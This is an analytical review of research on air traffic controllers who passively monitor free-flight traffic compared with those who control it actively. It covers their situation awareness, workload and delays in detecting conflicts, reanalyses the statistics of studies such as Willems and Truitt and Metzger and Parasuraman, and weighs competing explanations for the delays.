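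The Dutch results agree with the American ones on monitoring. Controllers had difficulty keeping track of free-flight traffic, and Hilburn and Pekela thought this might point to a fundamental problem with moving controllers into the new role. Endsley and colleagues found that free flight made controllers work harder, but in the Dutch results the amount of traffic seemed to affect workload more than whether the aircraft were in free flight.

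The two findings can be reconciled. Endsley and colleagues kept the amount of traffic roughly constant, so they could not compare its effect with that of the rules. Free flight could have raised workload in Jacksonville, but by less than several extra aircraft would have. The results of Galster and colleagues are also consistent with traffic being important.

Workload probably also depended on which tasks controllers could give up. The National Research Council, citing the Dutch group's 1997 work, says free flight may reduce the routine effort of making decisions and talking to pilots, but adds that the effort of monitoring may rise. If both happen, total workload could rise or fall. The Jacksonville controllers had more monitoring to do and talked to pilots as much as before, so a drop in their workload would have been surprising.

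The third Dutch experiment, reported in Pekela and Hilburn (1998), *Air Traffic Controller Strategies in Resolving Free Flight Traffic Conflicts*, tested a display meant to help controllers monitor traffic. It showed them the conflicts detected by the aircraft's own systems and the planned resolutions. Controllers were expected to intervene only when necessary. The display improved monitoring time and performance, and controllers generally liked it.

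Better information helped controllers while they were still monitors, but this is fairly weak evidence that they had been struggling for lack of information, because the display also did part of the detecting. Pointing out a conflict helps a controller whether the slowness came from inattention, disorderly traffic or not knowing the pilots' plans. It also changes the job, since the controller now depends partly on a machine to find conflicts. Pekela and Hilburn listed how controllers respond when the system behaves abnormally as a question for later work.

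### Three explanations for one late report

Suppose a controller who is monitoring free flight reports a conflict between Flight 12 and Flight 80 only 90 seconds before they lose separation. That is late, since in the earlier example a turn with two minutes left was not quite enough. The report could be late for at least three reasons.

The routes may be the cause. Hoekstra points out that when traffic follows airways, separation problems arise mainly at intersections, when one aircraft overtakes another, or when one changes altitude. Controllers therefore learn where to look. If Flight 80 is on a direct route that no other aircraft has flown that day, it may cross Flight 12's path at a point the controller has never had a reason to check. An active controller would have the same difficulty.

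Or the controller may not have known what the pilot intended. If Flight 80 was safely below Flight 12 until it began an unannounced climb 90 seconds before the loss of separation, even a perfectly attentive controller could not have seen the conflict on the radar before the climb. In that case, the advance notification time measures how late the pilot acted rather than how well the controller was monitoring.

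The third possibility is that the controller was passive, and was slow to see the conflict because neither flight required a decision. Both aircraft might have been flying steadily along familiar airways for ten minutes, with the conflict visible for most of that time. Only this case supports the claim that people notice less when they watch than when they act.

It is hard to separate passivity from ignorance of intentions. Controllers who issue the clearances know what the aircraft will do because the plan is their own. When pilots make the decisions, controllers lose that knowledge too, unless the pilots announce their plans or a display shows them. Free flight would have brought all of these changes together, so it was reasonable to test them together if the aim was to decide whether to adopt RTCA's proposal.

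The results are hard to apply to other kinds of monitoring without knowing why the monitors in these simulations struggled. An automated system could keep aircraft on fixed routes and show the controller every planned turn several minutes ahead. A controller supervising such a system might have little trouble if the monitors struggled because the traffic was disorderly and pilots acted without warning. But these features would help much less if the difficulty came from no longer making decisions.

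*Visual Search in Complex Displays* (Remington, Johnston and colleagues, 2000) describes four experiments in which controllers searched for conflicts while the researchers varied fixed routes and altitude restrictions independently. Because the task leaves out the question of who gives the clearances, researchers can isolate the effect of routes when they compare structured and unstructured traffic.

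To isolate the effect of passivity, an experiment has to change the controller's authority while keeping the routes, the conflicts and the available information about pilots' plans the same. The central feature of Metzger and Parasuraman's 2001 experiment was that it held the traffic constant across passive monitoring and active control.

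## Controllers who watched recorded traffic, 1997 to 1999

In two Federal Aviation Administration studies, controllers watched recordings of traffic that someone else had already directed. They could not change the traffic, so they were more passive than the controllers in Jacksonville, who could still overrule pilots. The recordings showed ordinary traffic rather than free flight, so disorderly routes could not explain any failure to keep track of it.

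### Replays of real errors

In 1993, American en route centers handled about 37 million aircraft and recorded 430 operational errors, or roughly one for every 86,000 aircraft. Because errors are so rare, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) replayed real ones in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*. They used SATORI, a system that rebuilds the radar picture from a center's computer tapes and plays it in step with the recorded radio calls.

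Twenty experienced controllers from the Atlanta center each watched replays of up to three errors, all from airspace they were qualified to control. There were 14 errors, and four controllers watched each one. Each replay covered the ten minutes before the error and stopped two minutes before separation was lost and again at the moment of the loss. The controllers knew that the replay would stop but not when, and the researchers had not told them that an error was coming. At each stop the controllers took a version of the SAGAT test, marking the aircraft on a map and answering questions about them.

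An average of 12.9 aircraft were present, and the controllers marked 67 percent of them. They often knew little about the aircraft they marked. Endsley and Rodgers compared their results with those of Mogford and Tansley (1991), who had used a similar procedure with trainees directing simulated traffic.

| Item recalled | Qualified controllers watching replays | Trainees directing traffic |
|---|---|---|
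| Heading | 48% | 82% |
| Altitude | 60% | 73% |
| Call sign (for the watchers, the number only) | 38% | 55% |
| Speed | 28% | 53% |

The trainees did better on every item despite having less experience, and Endsley and Rodgers thought this supported the idea that passive viewing reduces awareness. But the two groups saw different traffic, and the replays were unusually busy, with about 50 percent more aircraft than the Atlanta center's average. Other active controllers have done much worse than these trainees. In the flight-strip experiment by Vortac and colleagues, instructors who directed traffic with ordinary strips placed only 30 percent of the aircraft with the right call sign. The figure for the Atlanta watchers was about 26 percent, calculated by multiplying the share of aircraft they marked by the share of those with the right number.

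The amount of traffic had a clearer effect. Controllers marked a smaller share of the aircraft when there were more of them, and the number of aircraft accounted for about a third of the variation in that share. Recall fell quickly once there were more than eight to ten aircraft. Controllers in busy traffic also knew less about the altitude, speed and heading of the aircraft they had marked. The test may have exaggerated this effect. Controllers had to write down several facts about each aircraft from memory, and a blank counted as a wrong answer, so they had more to forget while writing when there were more aircraft. The relationship is also less certain than the 112 stops suggest, because they came from only 20 people and 14 stretches of traffic.

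The amount of traffic had no detectable effect on how well controllers identified pairs of aircraft that had lost separation or were about to. Endsley and Rodgers inferred that busy controllers prioritize this information over other details. That would be a sensible way to monitor, and it would mean that poor recall of speeds and call signs does little to predict whether a controller will notice a conflict.

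The results for the errors themselves are harder to interpret. Controllers named the right pair in 47 of 56 viewings at the moment separation was lost, but in only 6 at the stop two minutes earlier. Some pairs may not have been in conflict at the earlier stop, so the low count may not mean that controllers detected the conflicts very late. Three of the errors happened because the original controller had cleared an aircraft to climb or descend into another. If the clearance came in the last two minutes, nobody could have predicted the error from the radar picture at the earlier stop. Endsley and Rodgers also report that controllers correctly identified 86 percent of separation problems overall. This is hard to reconcile with 6 out of 56, unless Endsley and Rodgers left out the stops at which no pair was yet on course to lose separation, or counted them as correct.

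The controllers who had directed the traffic were often less aware of the errors than those who later watched the replays. Eight of the original controllers had not known that an error was happening. When other controllers watched those eight errors, they named the pair of aircraft in 27 of 32 viewings at the moment separation was lost. This does not show that watching is better than controlling, because Endsley and Rodgers chose traffic that an active controller had failed to keep apart, and the watchers had the advantage of being asked about separation when a researcher stopped the replay.

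The experiment had no comparison group directing the same traffic, so it cannot show how passive monitoring affected the controllers. Endsley and Rodgers suspected that it had lowered their awareness, and called for comparable data from simulations in which controllers directed the traffic.

### The same controllers in both roles

Willems and Truitt provided much of that comparison two years later. They recruited 16 controllers from 12 en route centers, who had been fully qualified for an average of nine years. The controllers learned an invented sector in four 40-minute practice sessions, then worked four recorded runs of 30 minutes each. They directed the traffic in two runs and monitored it in the other two. Each role had one low-load run, with a new aircraft about every two minutes, and one high-load run, with a new aircraft about every minute.

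The monitoring runs were meant to represent free flight, but the controllers watched a recording of traffic that an experienced controller had directed. They heard no radio calls, so they did not know what that controller had told the pilots to do. The data blocks updated automatically, which would have given them some of this information. Monitoring therefore removed both the authority to direct aircraft and some advance knowledge of where they would go.

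During each run, the controllers answered six SPAM questions, three about the present and three about the future. Afterwards they saw the final positions of the aircraft and had to match each aircraft with its data block from memory. They then rated their own awareness from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Monitoring, low load | Monitoring, high load | Control, low load | Control, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
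| Seconds to answer about the present | 2.71 | 6.21 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Seconds to answer about the future | 4.17 | 3.80 | 3.83 | 4.23 |
| Data blocks placed correctly | 52% | 37% | 64% | 43% |
| Workload rating during the run | 2.38 | 3.04 | 3.91 | 6.35 |
| Rating of own overall awareness | 6.75 | 7.38 | 7.31 | 6.19 |

In heavy traffic, monitors took about twice as long as active controllers to answer questions about the present. In light traffic they were slightly faster, though not significantly so. The controller's role made no significant difference to response times for questions about the future in either heavy or light traffic.

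Willems and Truitt say in their abstract that awareness was lower under monitoring and fell further as traffic increased. The recall scores fit this description, since monitors placed fewer data blocks at both traffic loads. The answer times fit much less well. Only one of the four monitoring averages is clearly slow, and answers to questions about the future, which are closest to what a controller needs to spot conflicts, show no loss.

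None of these is a measure of conflict detection. Willems and Truitt did not ask controllers to report conflicts, so they could not count missed conflicts or compare advance notification times. They did ask controllers a few questions about whether two named aircraft would be in conflict if nobody acted, but the hardest part of detection is picking out the pair from all the other possible pairs, and naming it removed that step. The study should therefore not be counted with experiments that timed conflict reports, although it compares the same two roles.

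The monitors also had little reason to look for conflicts, since they could do nothing about any they found. A controller responsible for reporting conflicts might search the screen more actively and remember the altitudes better when the phone rang.

### Sixteen people and three questions

The slow answers in heavy traffic are the main evidence that monitoring reduced awareness, so their reliability matters. Willems and Truitt compared the roles using an analysis of variance and got F(1, 47) = 26.8. F compares the size of an effect with the random variation around it, and 47 is the degrees of freedom for estimating that variation. With 16 people who each worked in both roles, we would expect 15. The analysis may have treated three questions to each person as independent cases, which would give 48 cases and 47 degrees of freedom.

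As with the repeated freezes in the Jacksonville experiment, this can make a result look more certain than it is. We can work out how much it might matter here. In the worst case, each person's three answers would show exactly the same difference between the roles, and the study would contain only 16 independent comparisons. F would then shrink in proportion to the degrees of freedom:

corrected F = 26.8 × 15 ÷ 47 = 8.6

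With 16 people, F has to exceed about 4.5 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the difference in heavy traffic would still be significant. Willems and Truitt also concluded, from a three-way interaction with F = 12.7, that the effect of role depended on both the load and the type of question. The same correction reduces this F to 4.1, just below the threshold, so it is less certain that monitoring affected knowledge of the present but not of the future.

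Another problem, which this correction cannot fix, is that each combination of role and load had its own questions and its own traffic recording or simulation. The average of 6.21 seconds comes from 48 answers to only three questions about the present. If one of those questions named two aircraft whose data blocks were hard to find, everyone would have been slow to answer it. An extra 9.6 seconds on that question alone would raise the average by 3.2 seconds, which is the whole difference between monitors and active controllers in heavy traffic.

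The answer times in that run varied much more than in the others, with a standard deviation of 4.9 seconds, compared with 2.9 for active controllers at the same load. One hard question could explain this, but so could a few controllers who had stopped paying close attention. Willems and Truitt could have separated the two explanations by having half the controllers monitor each set of traffic and the other half actively control it. We can be fairly confident that people answered these three questions slowly, but less confident that monitoring was the reason.

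### The time before the question

The answer times also leave out how long the controller took to pick up the phone, which Willems and Truitt recorded separately as a measure of workload.

They do not give the average pick-up times, but their analysis contains enough information to calculate the difference. In heavy traffic, 16 controllers took six question calls in each role, or 192 calls altogether. With two equal groups, the variation due to the role equals a quarter of the number of calls multiplied by the square of the difference between the averages. Willems and Truitt give that variation as 1,324:

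192 ÷ 4 × difference² = 1,324, so the difference is about 5.3 seconds

Active controllers in heavy traffic took 5.3 seconds longer than monitors to pick up the phone, but then answered questions about the present 3.2 seconds faster. Assuming the questions took equally long to read to both groups, active controllers finished answering about two seconds later than monitors, counting from the first ring.

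This weakens the claim that active controllers had faster access to information. Monitors may have picked up at once, while looking at something else, whereas active controllers could finish a clearance and glance over the screen first. If so, the shorter answer time measures how quickly active controllers could find information at a moment they had chosen, which may differ from how quickly they could find it when a conflict arose.

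There is still a good case for timing only the answer, because a controller cannot start looking for the aircraft until the question identifies them. The delay before the question occurred mostly because active controllers were busy talking to pilots, which does not mean they were unaware of the traffic. Adding that delay to the answer time would combine workload and awareness in one measure.

The other results also count against the idea that active controllers were faster simply because they had prepared themselves. They took just as long to pick up the phone for questions about the future, but answered those no faster than the monitors did. This also counts against the possibility that they hurried their answers because pilots were waiting, since they should then have rushed both kinds of question. Two observers scored every answer, but the analysis of the questions covers only times,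 so it does not show whether the faster answers were also correct.

So the answer times may well show that active controllers in heavy traffic could find information about the present situation faster once they had stopped to listen, but not that they could respond faster to something unexpected. The total time from the first ring is more relevant to that, and by that measure the monitors were faster.

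### Looking without remembering

The recall test avoids the problem of the phone because it took place after the traffic had stopped. Active controllers placed 12 percentage points more of the data blocks correctly in light traffic and 6 points more in heavy traffic. The overall difference between the roles was significant (p = .031). The analysis had 12 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it included 13 of the 16 controllers. Unlike the analysis of answer times, it does not seem to count the same person several times, but it also compares different recordings.

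This is some of the most direct support so far for Hopkin's argument that controllers remember their own actions better. Active controllers had spoken to each pilot by call sign and decided where the aircraft should go. Willems and Truitt suggest that monitors also had less reason to make a plan for the traffic, since the pilots would follow it only by chance. But an active controller could remember a call sign from using it on the radio without knowing any better which aircraft were about to conflict.

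The monitors remembered less even though they looked at the radar display about as often as active controllers did. Willems and Truitt tracked everyone's eyes and found that monitors paused on the display about 315 times every five minutes, compared with 309 for active controllers. In heavy traffic, active controllers looked from one kind of object to another in a less predictable order than monitors did. Willems and Truitt suspect that active controllers were looking for particular information to carry out their plans, while monitors were letting events on the screen guide their eyes.

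That explanation would fit the out-of-the-loop problem, but the eye movements cannot confirm it. An unpredictable order of glances might come from a deliberate search or from answering whichever pilot called next. The result does show that whether someone is looking at the screen is a poor predictor of how much they will remember.

### Feeling aware

Across both traffic loads, the controllers rated their overall awareness at 7.1 when monitoring and 6.8 when controlling. In heavy traffic the gap was wider, at 7.4 against 6.2. They therefore rated their awareness highest in the run where they answered most slowly and remembered least. They gave these ratings straight after the recall test, which had given them a chance to notice how much they had forgotten.

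Willems and Truitt warned that monitoring could make controllers wrongly feel that they had good awareness of the traffic. A controller who felt this way might not ask for help or look harder at the screen. There had been signs of the same problem in the Jacksonville self-ratings, but too many answers were missing. In Willems and Truitt's study, all 16 controllers seem to have given ratings after every run.

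Monitors may have felt confident because their workload was low. A controller who is struggling to keep up has good reason to suspect they have missed something, and monitors didn't have that warning. In heavy traffic, monitors rated their workload at 3.0 during the run, while active controllers rated theirs at 6.4. Unanswered prompts counted as 10, which could have raised the active controllers' average, but a question after the run about how hard they had worked showed a similar difference, 3.6 against 7.8. The active controllers' workload also rose over the half-hour, while the monitors' stayed almost flat.

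People often lose awareness when they are overloaded. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose in a task operating unmanned vehicles. In such a task, people could judge their awareness reasonably well by how busy they felt. This method would fail for someone who had lost track of the traffic because there was too little to do, and a manager could make the same mistake by taking the monitors' low workload ratings as a sign that all was well.

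The evidence for a false feeling of awareness is fairly weak. Load affected the ratings differently in the two roles (p = .023), but Willems and Truitt called this only a trend because they had tested four kinds of awareness and set a stricter threshold. In light traffic, controllers also rated their knowledge of where aircraft were lower when monitoring (5.6) than when controlling (6.9), so they may have noticed part of their loss of awareness.

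In heavy traffic, the monitors rated their awareness of possible losses of separation at 6.9, compared with 6.3 for active controllers. This confidence could have been justified. They answered questions about the future as quickly as active controllers did, and their confidence may have reflected that. Taking six seconds to say which of two aircraft is higher does no harm if both are safe and the answer is on the screen. Willems and Truitt did not measure how many conflicts the monitors would have missed or found late, so their study cannot show whether the confidence was false.

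## Metzger and Parasuraman's direct comparison, 2001

Metzger and Parasuraman compared active control and passive monitoring again in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001). This time the traffic was the same in both roles, and controllers reported the conflicts they found. Their experiment is the best-known test of whether controllers who only monitor traffic find conflicts late.

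### The same traffic, turned around

*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026) summarizes the paper's design and results. Each certified controller worked under four conditions in a medium-fidelity simulator, monitoring passively or controlling actively in moderate or heavy traffic. Moderate traffic averaged 11 aircraft and heavy traffic 17, the same numbers Galster and colleagues had used.

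In the passive role, the controllers' only task was to click a button when they noticed a pair of aircraft that was going to lose separation. In the active role, they had to find such pairs and resolve the conflicts by issuing clearances.

The researchers used each traffic scenario in both roles, but rotated the map and changed the call signs and waypoint names the second time. For example, if Flight 12 first came from the northwest and Flight 80 from the southwest, a quarter turn clockwise would bring them from the northeast and the northwest. They would still meet at a right angle after the same number of minutes. A controller would probably not recognize the pair, but the conflict would be as hard to spot as before, which removes the main weakness of Willems and Truitt's comparison.

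Rotation makes the traffic identical only at the start, though. Once an active controller turns Flight 80, the traffic no longer follows the script, and the turn might prevent a later conflict or delay it by a minute. Monitors cannot change the traffic, so they see every conflict as scripted.

Both roles had the same routes, so disorderly routes cannot explain any difference between them. The experiment does not separate the effect of losing authority from the effect of losing advance knowledge about what the aircraft will do.

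The sample size is uncertain because the paper's abstract mentions 18 controllers and the summary 14. The miss rates, 65.18 percent in heavy traffic and 14.73 percent in moderate traffic, suggest that the analysis used 14. Fourteen controllers with 16 conflicts each makes 224 conflicts, and 146 and 33 misses out of 224 give exactly those rates. With 18 controllers, no equal number of conflicts up to 30 each gives 65.18 percent. Four controllers may have taken part but been left out of the analysis.

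### A delay of two minutes, but only in heavy traffic

| Measure | Result | Effect of the role |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts missed | 14.73% in moderate traffic, 65.18% in heavy traffic | Not significant |
| Average notice at both traffic levels | 250.85 seconds when controlling, 197.12 when monitoring | Significant |
| Average notice in heavy traffic | 117.51 seconds less when monitoring | Accounts for the overall difference |
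| Altitudes recalled | 16.67% when controlling, 6.25% when monitoring | Marginal |
| Horizontal positions recalled | Under 30% | None found |
| Mental workload | Higher in heavy traffic | Not significant |

Averaged over both traffic levels, monitors gave 53.73 seconds less notice than active controllers. In heavy traffic they gave 117.51 seconds less. We can use these two numbers to estimate what happened in moderate traffic. If the overall averages give equal weight to moderate and heavy traffic, then:

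(117.51 + moderate difference) ÷ 2 = 53.73, so the moderate difference is about −10 seconds

The negative sign means that monitors reported conflicts about 10 seconds earlier than active controllers in moderate traffic, if the averages weight each traffic condition equally. If the averages count every report equally, the same calculation makes monitors about 28 seconds later, because controllers reported far more conflicts in moderate traffic. Analyses in which everyone works under every condition usually weight the conditions equally, so the first estimate is more likely. Metzger and Parasuraman found no disadvantage to monitoring in moderate traffic, which is consistent with a small difference in either direction.

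The 117.51-second delay in heavy traffic is large enough to matter. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 15.7 miles in that time. Two aircraft on a collision course at that speed get about 22 miles closer if they are flying at right angles, and about 31 miles closer if they are flying head-on. A delay of about this length made a 20-degree turn insufficient in the earlier example of Flights 12 and 80.

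This pattern goes against the idea that monitoring frees attention. Active controllers with 17 aircraft had to look for conflicts, plan solutions and talk to pilots, yet they reported conflicts earlier than people who only had to look. The pattern fits Hopkin's argument about memory better, since controllers have more to remember when a sector is busy.

The recall results give that argument only weak support. Active controllers remembered more altitudes, but the smallest whole numbers that produce the two percentages are 8 and 3 correct answers out of 48. If those were the real counts, the difference was only five answers. Active controllers also forgot roughly five in six altitudes, so remembering altitudes can hardly be the main reason they found conflicts earlier. They probably benefited from knowing something the test did not cover, such as which pairs they had already checked.

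The workload results differ from those of Willems and Truitt, whose monitors reported much less work than active controllers. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that the effort of resolving conflicts offset any effort active controllers saved on monitoring. Workload may also have been so high in every condition that the measures could not detect a difference. Another likely reason is that Willems and Truitt had given their monitors nothing to report, whereas these monitors had to search the traffic for conflicts.

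### Monitors did not miss significantly more conflicts

Metzger and Parasuraman found that heavy traffic and passive monitoring both slowed conflict detection. The number of missed conflicts depended on the amount of traffic and the type of event, but the controller's role made no significant difference. In their abstract, they write that heavy traffic and passive control both made conflict detection worse, which could be misread to mean that monitors were less reliable as well as slower.

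People also cite the miss rate without its context. *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues, 2007) gives it as 65 percent, which was the rate in heavy traffic. The rate averaged about 40 percent over both traffic levels, and it included misses by active controllers as well as monitors.

With 14 people, a difference of several percentage points between the two roles could easily have gone undetected, so the result does not show that they were equally reliable. But any such difference was probably small compared with the effect of traffic, which raised the miss rate by 50 points.

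Loft and colleagues think controllers are unlikely to miss so many conflicts at work, and they attribute the misses to the way researchers run these experiments. Experimenters tell controllers to count a pair of aircraft as a conflict only if it would break the separation minimum, and they often provide no tools for predicting where the aircraft will be. Working controllers instead leave extra room and act on pairs that would probably have stayed far enough apart.

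Loft's group changed these conditions. They showed 13 experienced controllers from Brisbane and 7 trainees 36 pairs of aircraft, one pair at a time, with tools that displayed distances and projected courses, and asked whether they would intervene. The controllers and trainees always chose to intervene when the aircraft would pass within 5 miles of each other. This makes it unlikely that Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers were simply bad at judging conflicts. It does not show which change helped most, because Loft's controllers also had no other traffic to search through.

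### Average times from a minority of conflicts

Controllers reported only about a third of the conflicts in heavy traffic, and the notification times come only from those. If each controller had 16 conflicts at each traffic level, split evenly between the roles, they reported 78 of the 224 in heavy traffic. That is an average of fewer than three per controller in each role, compared with almost seven in moderate traffic. The evidence is therefore thinnest for heavy traffic, where monitors reported conflicts later than active controllers did.

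Similar miss rates in the two roles do not solve this problem, because controllers could miss different conflicts in each role. For example, they might report two of six conflicts in heavy traffic in each role. When controlling, they might report one conflict 350 seconds ahead and a second 240 seconds ahead. When monitoring, they might report the second conflict, again 240 seconds ahead, and a third 110 seconds ahead. The miss rates would be identical, and the average warning would be two minutes shorter when monitoring (175 seconds instead of 295), even though controllers reported the only conflict they caught in both roles equally early.

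This could explain the real result only if active controllers lost the conflicts they would otherwise have reported late. That could happen because the longer a conflict goes unnoticed, the more likely the controller is to remove it by accident when moving one of the aircraft for another reason. The active controllers' average would then come mainly from conflicts they found early, while the monitors' average would still include late reports because monitors don't move aircraft. The effect would be more common in heavy traffic, where more conflicts go unnoticed for longer.

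There are two ways to reduce the problem. One is to count every missed conflict as zero seconds of notice. Assuming the same miss rate in both roles, the difference in heavy traffic then shrinks from 118 seconds to about 41:

117.51 × 78 ÷ 224 = 40.9 seconds

That is a fairer estimate of how much warning controllers lose by monitoring, over all the conflicts in a busy sector, and the loss is still substantial, at about five and a half miles of flight. The other way is to compare only the conflicts that the same controller reported in both roles. This is possible because every conflict has a rotated counterpart, but with so few reports there would be few complete pairs.

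Accidental removal of conflicts seems unlikely to explain all of the two-minute gap, because it would have to remove a large share of the late conflicts while leaving the overall miss rates about the same. Still, 117.51 seconds is a much less precise estimate than its decimal places suggest.

### Noticing later or waiting longer

Even for the conflicts that controllers reported in both roles, monitors may have noticed a conflict as early as active controllers did but applied a stricter threshold for reporting it. Active controllers need time to choose a solution, call the pilot, listen to the readback and let the aircraft turn, so they have good reason to act as soon as a pair of aircraft looks suspicious. Monitors who only click a button lose nothing by watching the pair for another minute to make sure.

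Psychologists separate these possibilities with evidence accumulation models, which treat a decision as the gradual collection of evidence until there is enough to respond. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, review their use in air traffic control and other safety-critical work. The rate of accumulation reflects how well a person is processing the information, including how much attention they give it. The threshold is the amount of evidence they require before responding. In the simplest version:

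decision time = evidence required ÷ rate of accumulation

A controller who needs 120 units of evidence and collects one unit a second will respond after 120 seconds. Another controller could take 240 seconds because they collect evidence half as fast or because they require twice as much. The average time is the same in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by fitting the model to the whole spread of response times along with the errors. Requiring more evidence generally makes people slower but more accurate, while collecting evidence more slowly makes them slower and less accurate.

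Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors were slower but not significantly less accurate, which seems to suggest a higher threshold. But misses are a poor test of this, because a monitor who waits for more evidence will sometimes still be waiting at the deadline, when separation is lost, which counts as a miss. Boag and colleagues describe experiments in which people who raised their thresholds under tight deadlines failed to respond in time much more often. False reports are a better test, since a cautious monitor should make few of them.

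The models also come from studies of much shorter decisions. Average response times in the reviewed studies were roughly 2 to 10 seconds, whereas a controller may look at a pair of aircraft, leave it and return to it several times over five minutes.

Loft and colleagues' model is more useful for judging whether a stricter threshold could produce such a long delay. It assumes that controllers allow for each aircraft flying faster or slower than expected, by 2 percent for experienced controllers and 1 percent for trainees, with some random variation, and that they intervene if any of the possible positions would bring the pair too close. The model correctly predicted that experienced controllers would intervene more often than trainees on pairs that would pass more than 5 miles apart.

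Two aircraft flying at 480 knots on routes that cross at right angles would pass 4.5 miles apart if both held their speed. If each aircraft's speed could vary by 2 percent, every minute of remaining flight would add about 0.23 miles of uncertainty in either direction, so six minutes before the closest point, they could pass anywhere from 3.1 to 5.9 miles apart. A controller who reports any pair that might lose separation would report this one immediately, while a controller who wants to be sure would have to wait until 2.2 minutes before the closest point, about two minutes before separation is lost. The second report would come almost four minutes later, even though both controllers noticed the pair at the same time and understood it equally well.

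A difference in thresholds could therefore easily produce a two-minute delay, but only for conflicts near the 5-mile limit. Flights 12 and 80 would reach the same point at the same time, so with the same allowance a controller could be sure of their conflict more than 20 minutes ahead. A stricter threshold can explain less of the delay the more directly the scripted aircraft were flying towards each other.

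### Two different questions

Controllers may also have answered different questions in the two roles. An active controller decides whether to intervene with a pair of aircraft, while a monitor decides whether the pair is in conflict, and the answers often differ. Loft and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Bisseret in which only 30 percent of the pairs that experienced controllers acted on would have lost separation. On average, those controllers wanted about 10 miles or 3,000 feet between aircraft before calling a pair safe. Trainees were better at telling conflicts from safe pairs, apparently because they tried to calculate the outcome precisely. The experienced controllers made rougher estimates and preferred to be cautious.

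How long controllers take to answer also depends on which question they are asked. Pompanon and Raufaste (2009), in *The Intervention Trigger Model*, showed 30 experienced French controllers 56 pairs of aircraft, one pair at a time. They asked half whether the aircraft would be in conflict and the other half whether they would intervene.

| Type of pair | "Is it a conflict?" | "Would you intervene?" |
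|---|---|---|
| Diverging, different altitudes | 2.16 seconds | 1.98 seconds |
| Diverging, same altitude | 2.24 seconds | 1.91 seconds |
| Not diverging, same altitude, same speed | 5.39 seconds | 3.75 seconds |
| Not diverging, same altitude, different speeds | 5.07 seconds | 3.98 seconds |

The question controllers were asked made no significant difference when they could dismiss a pair of aircraft at a glance. But when they had to estimate how close the aircraft would come, those deciding whether to intervene answered 1.1 to 1.6 seconds sooner. They may have needed less evidence or skipped part of the calculation.

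Pompanon and Raufaste's experiment is the closest test of the threshold explanation, and it supports the idea that people judge conflicts faster when they are deciding whether to act. But all the participants judged developing situations on a screen without controlling any traffic, so the experiment did not compare monitoring with active control. The difference was also tiny, at 1.6 seconds for each of the harder judgments, and a monitor would have to make more than 70 of them to lose 117 seconds. If the question people are answering explains the delay, monitors must keep returning to a doubtful pair of aircraft and waiting for the situation to become clearer, which the experiment did not test.

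The result in moderate traffic is a bigger problem for the threshold explanation. Monitors had the same button and the same definition of a conflict in moderate traffic (11 aircraft) as in heavy traffic (17). If they waited until they were certain in heavy traffic, they should have done so in moderate traffic too, but there they reported conflicts about as early as active controllers did.

One possible explanation is that active controllers changed their threshold for calling a pair of aircraft a conflict. Boag and colleagues report that people consistently lower their thresholds under time pressure, and that controllers become readier to call a conflict. Active controllers with 17 aircraft would have had little time and might have acted on weaker evidence, while monitors had no reason to change. This is plausible, but it requires active controllers to have felt more time pressure than monitors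 in heavy traffic, and the workload measures showed no significant difference between the roles.

A simpler explanation of the pattern is that monitors notice conflicts later. They have to find a conflict before judging it, and experiments with isolated pairs leave that step out. *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* (2020), an eye-tracking study with engineering students, used only two moving dots and notes that search could become crucial with more objects. At 2.5 seconds a pair, checking all 55 pairs among 11 aircraft would take a little over two minutes, and checking all 136 pairs among 17 would take almost six. Controllers don't check every pair like this, but the comparison shows how much it helps in a busy sector to know already which pairs to ignore. Active controllers who have assigned the altitudes themselves have that advantage, though it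 would hardly matter in a quiet sector.

Active controllers, however, also have more to remember, such as putting Flight 80 back on course after its turn. In the experiments that Boag and colleagues review, having to remember a later task slowed people's processing of conflicts and raised their thresholds. If the same happened to the active controllers here, the benefit of being in control must have been large enough to outweigh these effects.

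Later noticing is therefore the better explanation, but not by much. A few additional comparisons would help to decide between them:

| Comparison | If monitors notice later | If monitors wait for more certainty |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | As many as active controllers, or more | Fewer than active controllers |
| Aircraft heading straight for each other | Still a long delay | Little delay |
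| First long look at the pair, from eye tracking | Later than active controllers | About as early |
| Instruction to report any pair that might conflict | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |

Researchers could try the last of these quite easily. In *A Theory and Model of Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control*, Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2009) used instructions to change controllers' safety margins, and the controllers' decisions shifted as the model predicted. Researchers could instruct both monitors and active controllers to report early, and see whether monitors were still slower.

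### An unfamiliar job with nothing to decide

Metzger and Parasuraman acknowledge that their controllers were not used to traffic without fixed routes. They suggest that training might reduce the delay, and that some military controllers, who have more experience with such traffic, might do better.

This only partly answers the objection. The unfamiliar routes were the same in both roles, so on their own they cannot explain why monitors did worse. But the monitoring role was also unfamiliar. Controllers had spent years directing aircraft and almost no time watching pilots keep themselves apart, so they may not have known how to monitor well. An experienced active controller might build a mental picture of the traffic through a routine of greeting each pilot, checking the flight's route and deciding on its altitude. A monitor needs a different routine, which the Jacksonville controllers started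 to develop within hours by asking pilots about their plans. Military experience with disorderly routes would not necessarily help with this, since military controllers also give instructions.

To find out how much practice would reduce the delay, researchers would have to train controllers as monitors for weeks and test them again. Practice might remove most of the delay. It could also make monitors more relaxed, since they would see pilots resolve one conflict after another without help.

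Motivation is another concern. A monitor who clicks late suffers no consequences, whereas an active controller who acts late has to deal with two aircraft that are dangerously close. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers working with automation, found that people doing a real monitoring job seemed to process information actively when they thought they might have to make a decision, and to relax when they didn't. The only decision Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors had to make about the traffic was whether to click. A free-flight controller with the power to overrule pilots might have watched more actively.

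Poor motivation or a vigilance decrement should have delayed reports in moderate traffic as well, unless conflicts among 11 aircraft are so easy to see that even a relaxed or bored monitor finds them early. Boredom ought to be worst in the quieter sessions, and monitors did well in those. But the simulator sessions were too short to show whether controllers would keep watching carefully after months in which almost nothing went wrong.

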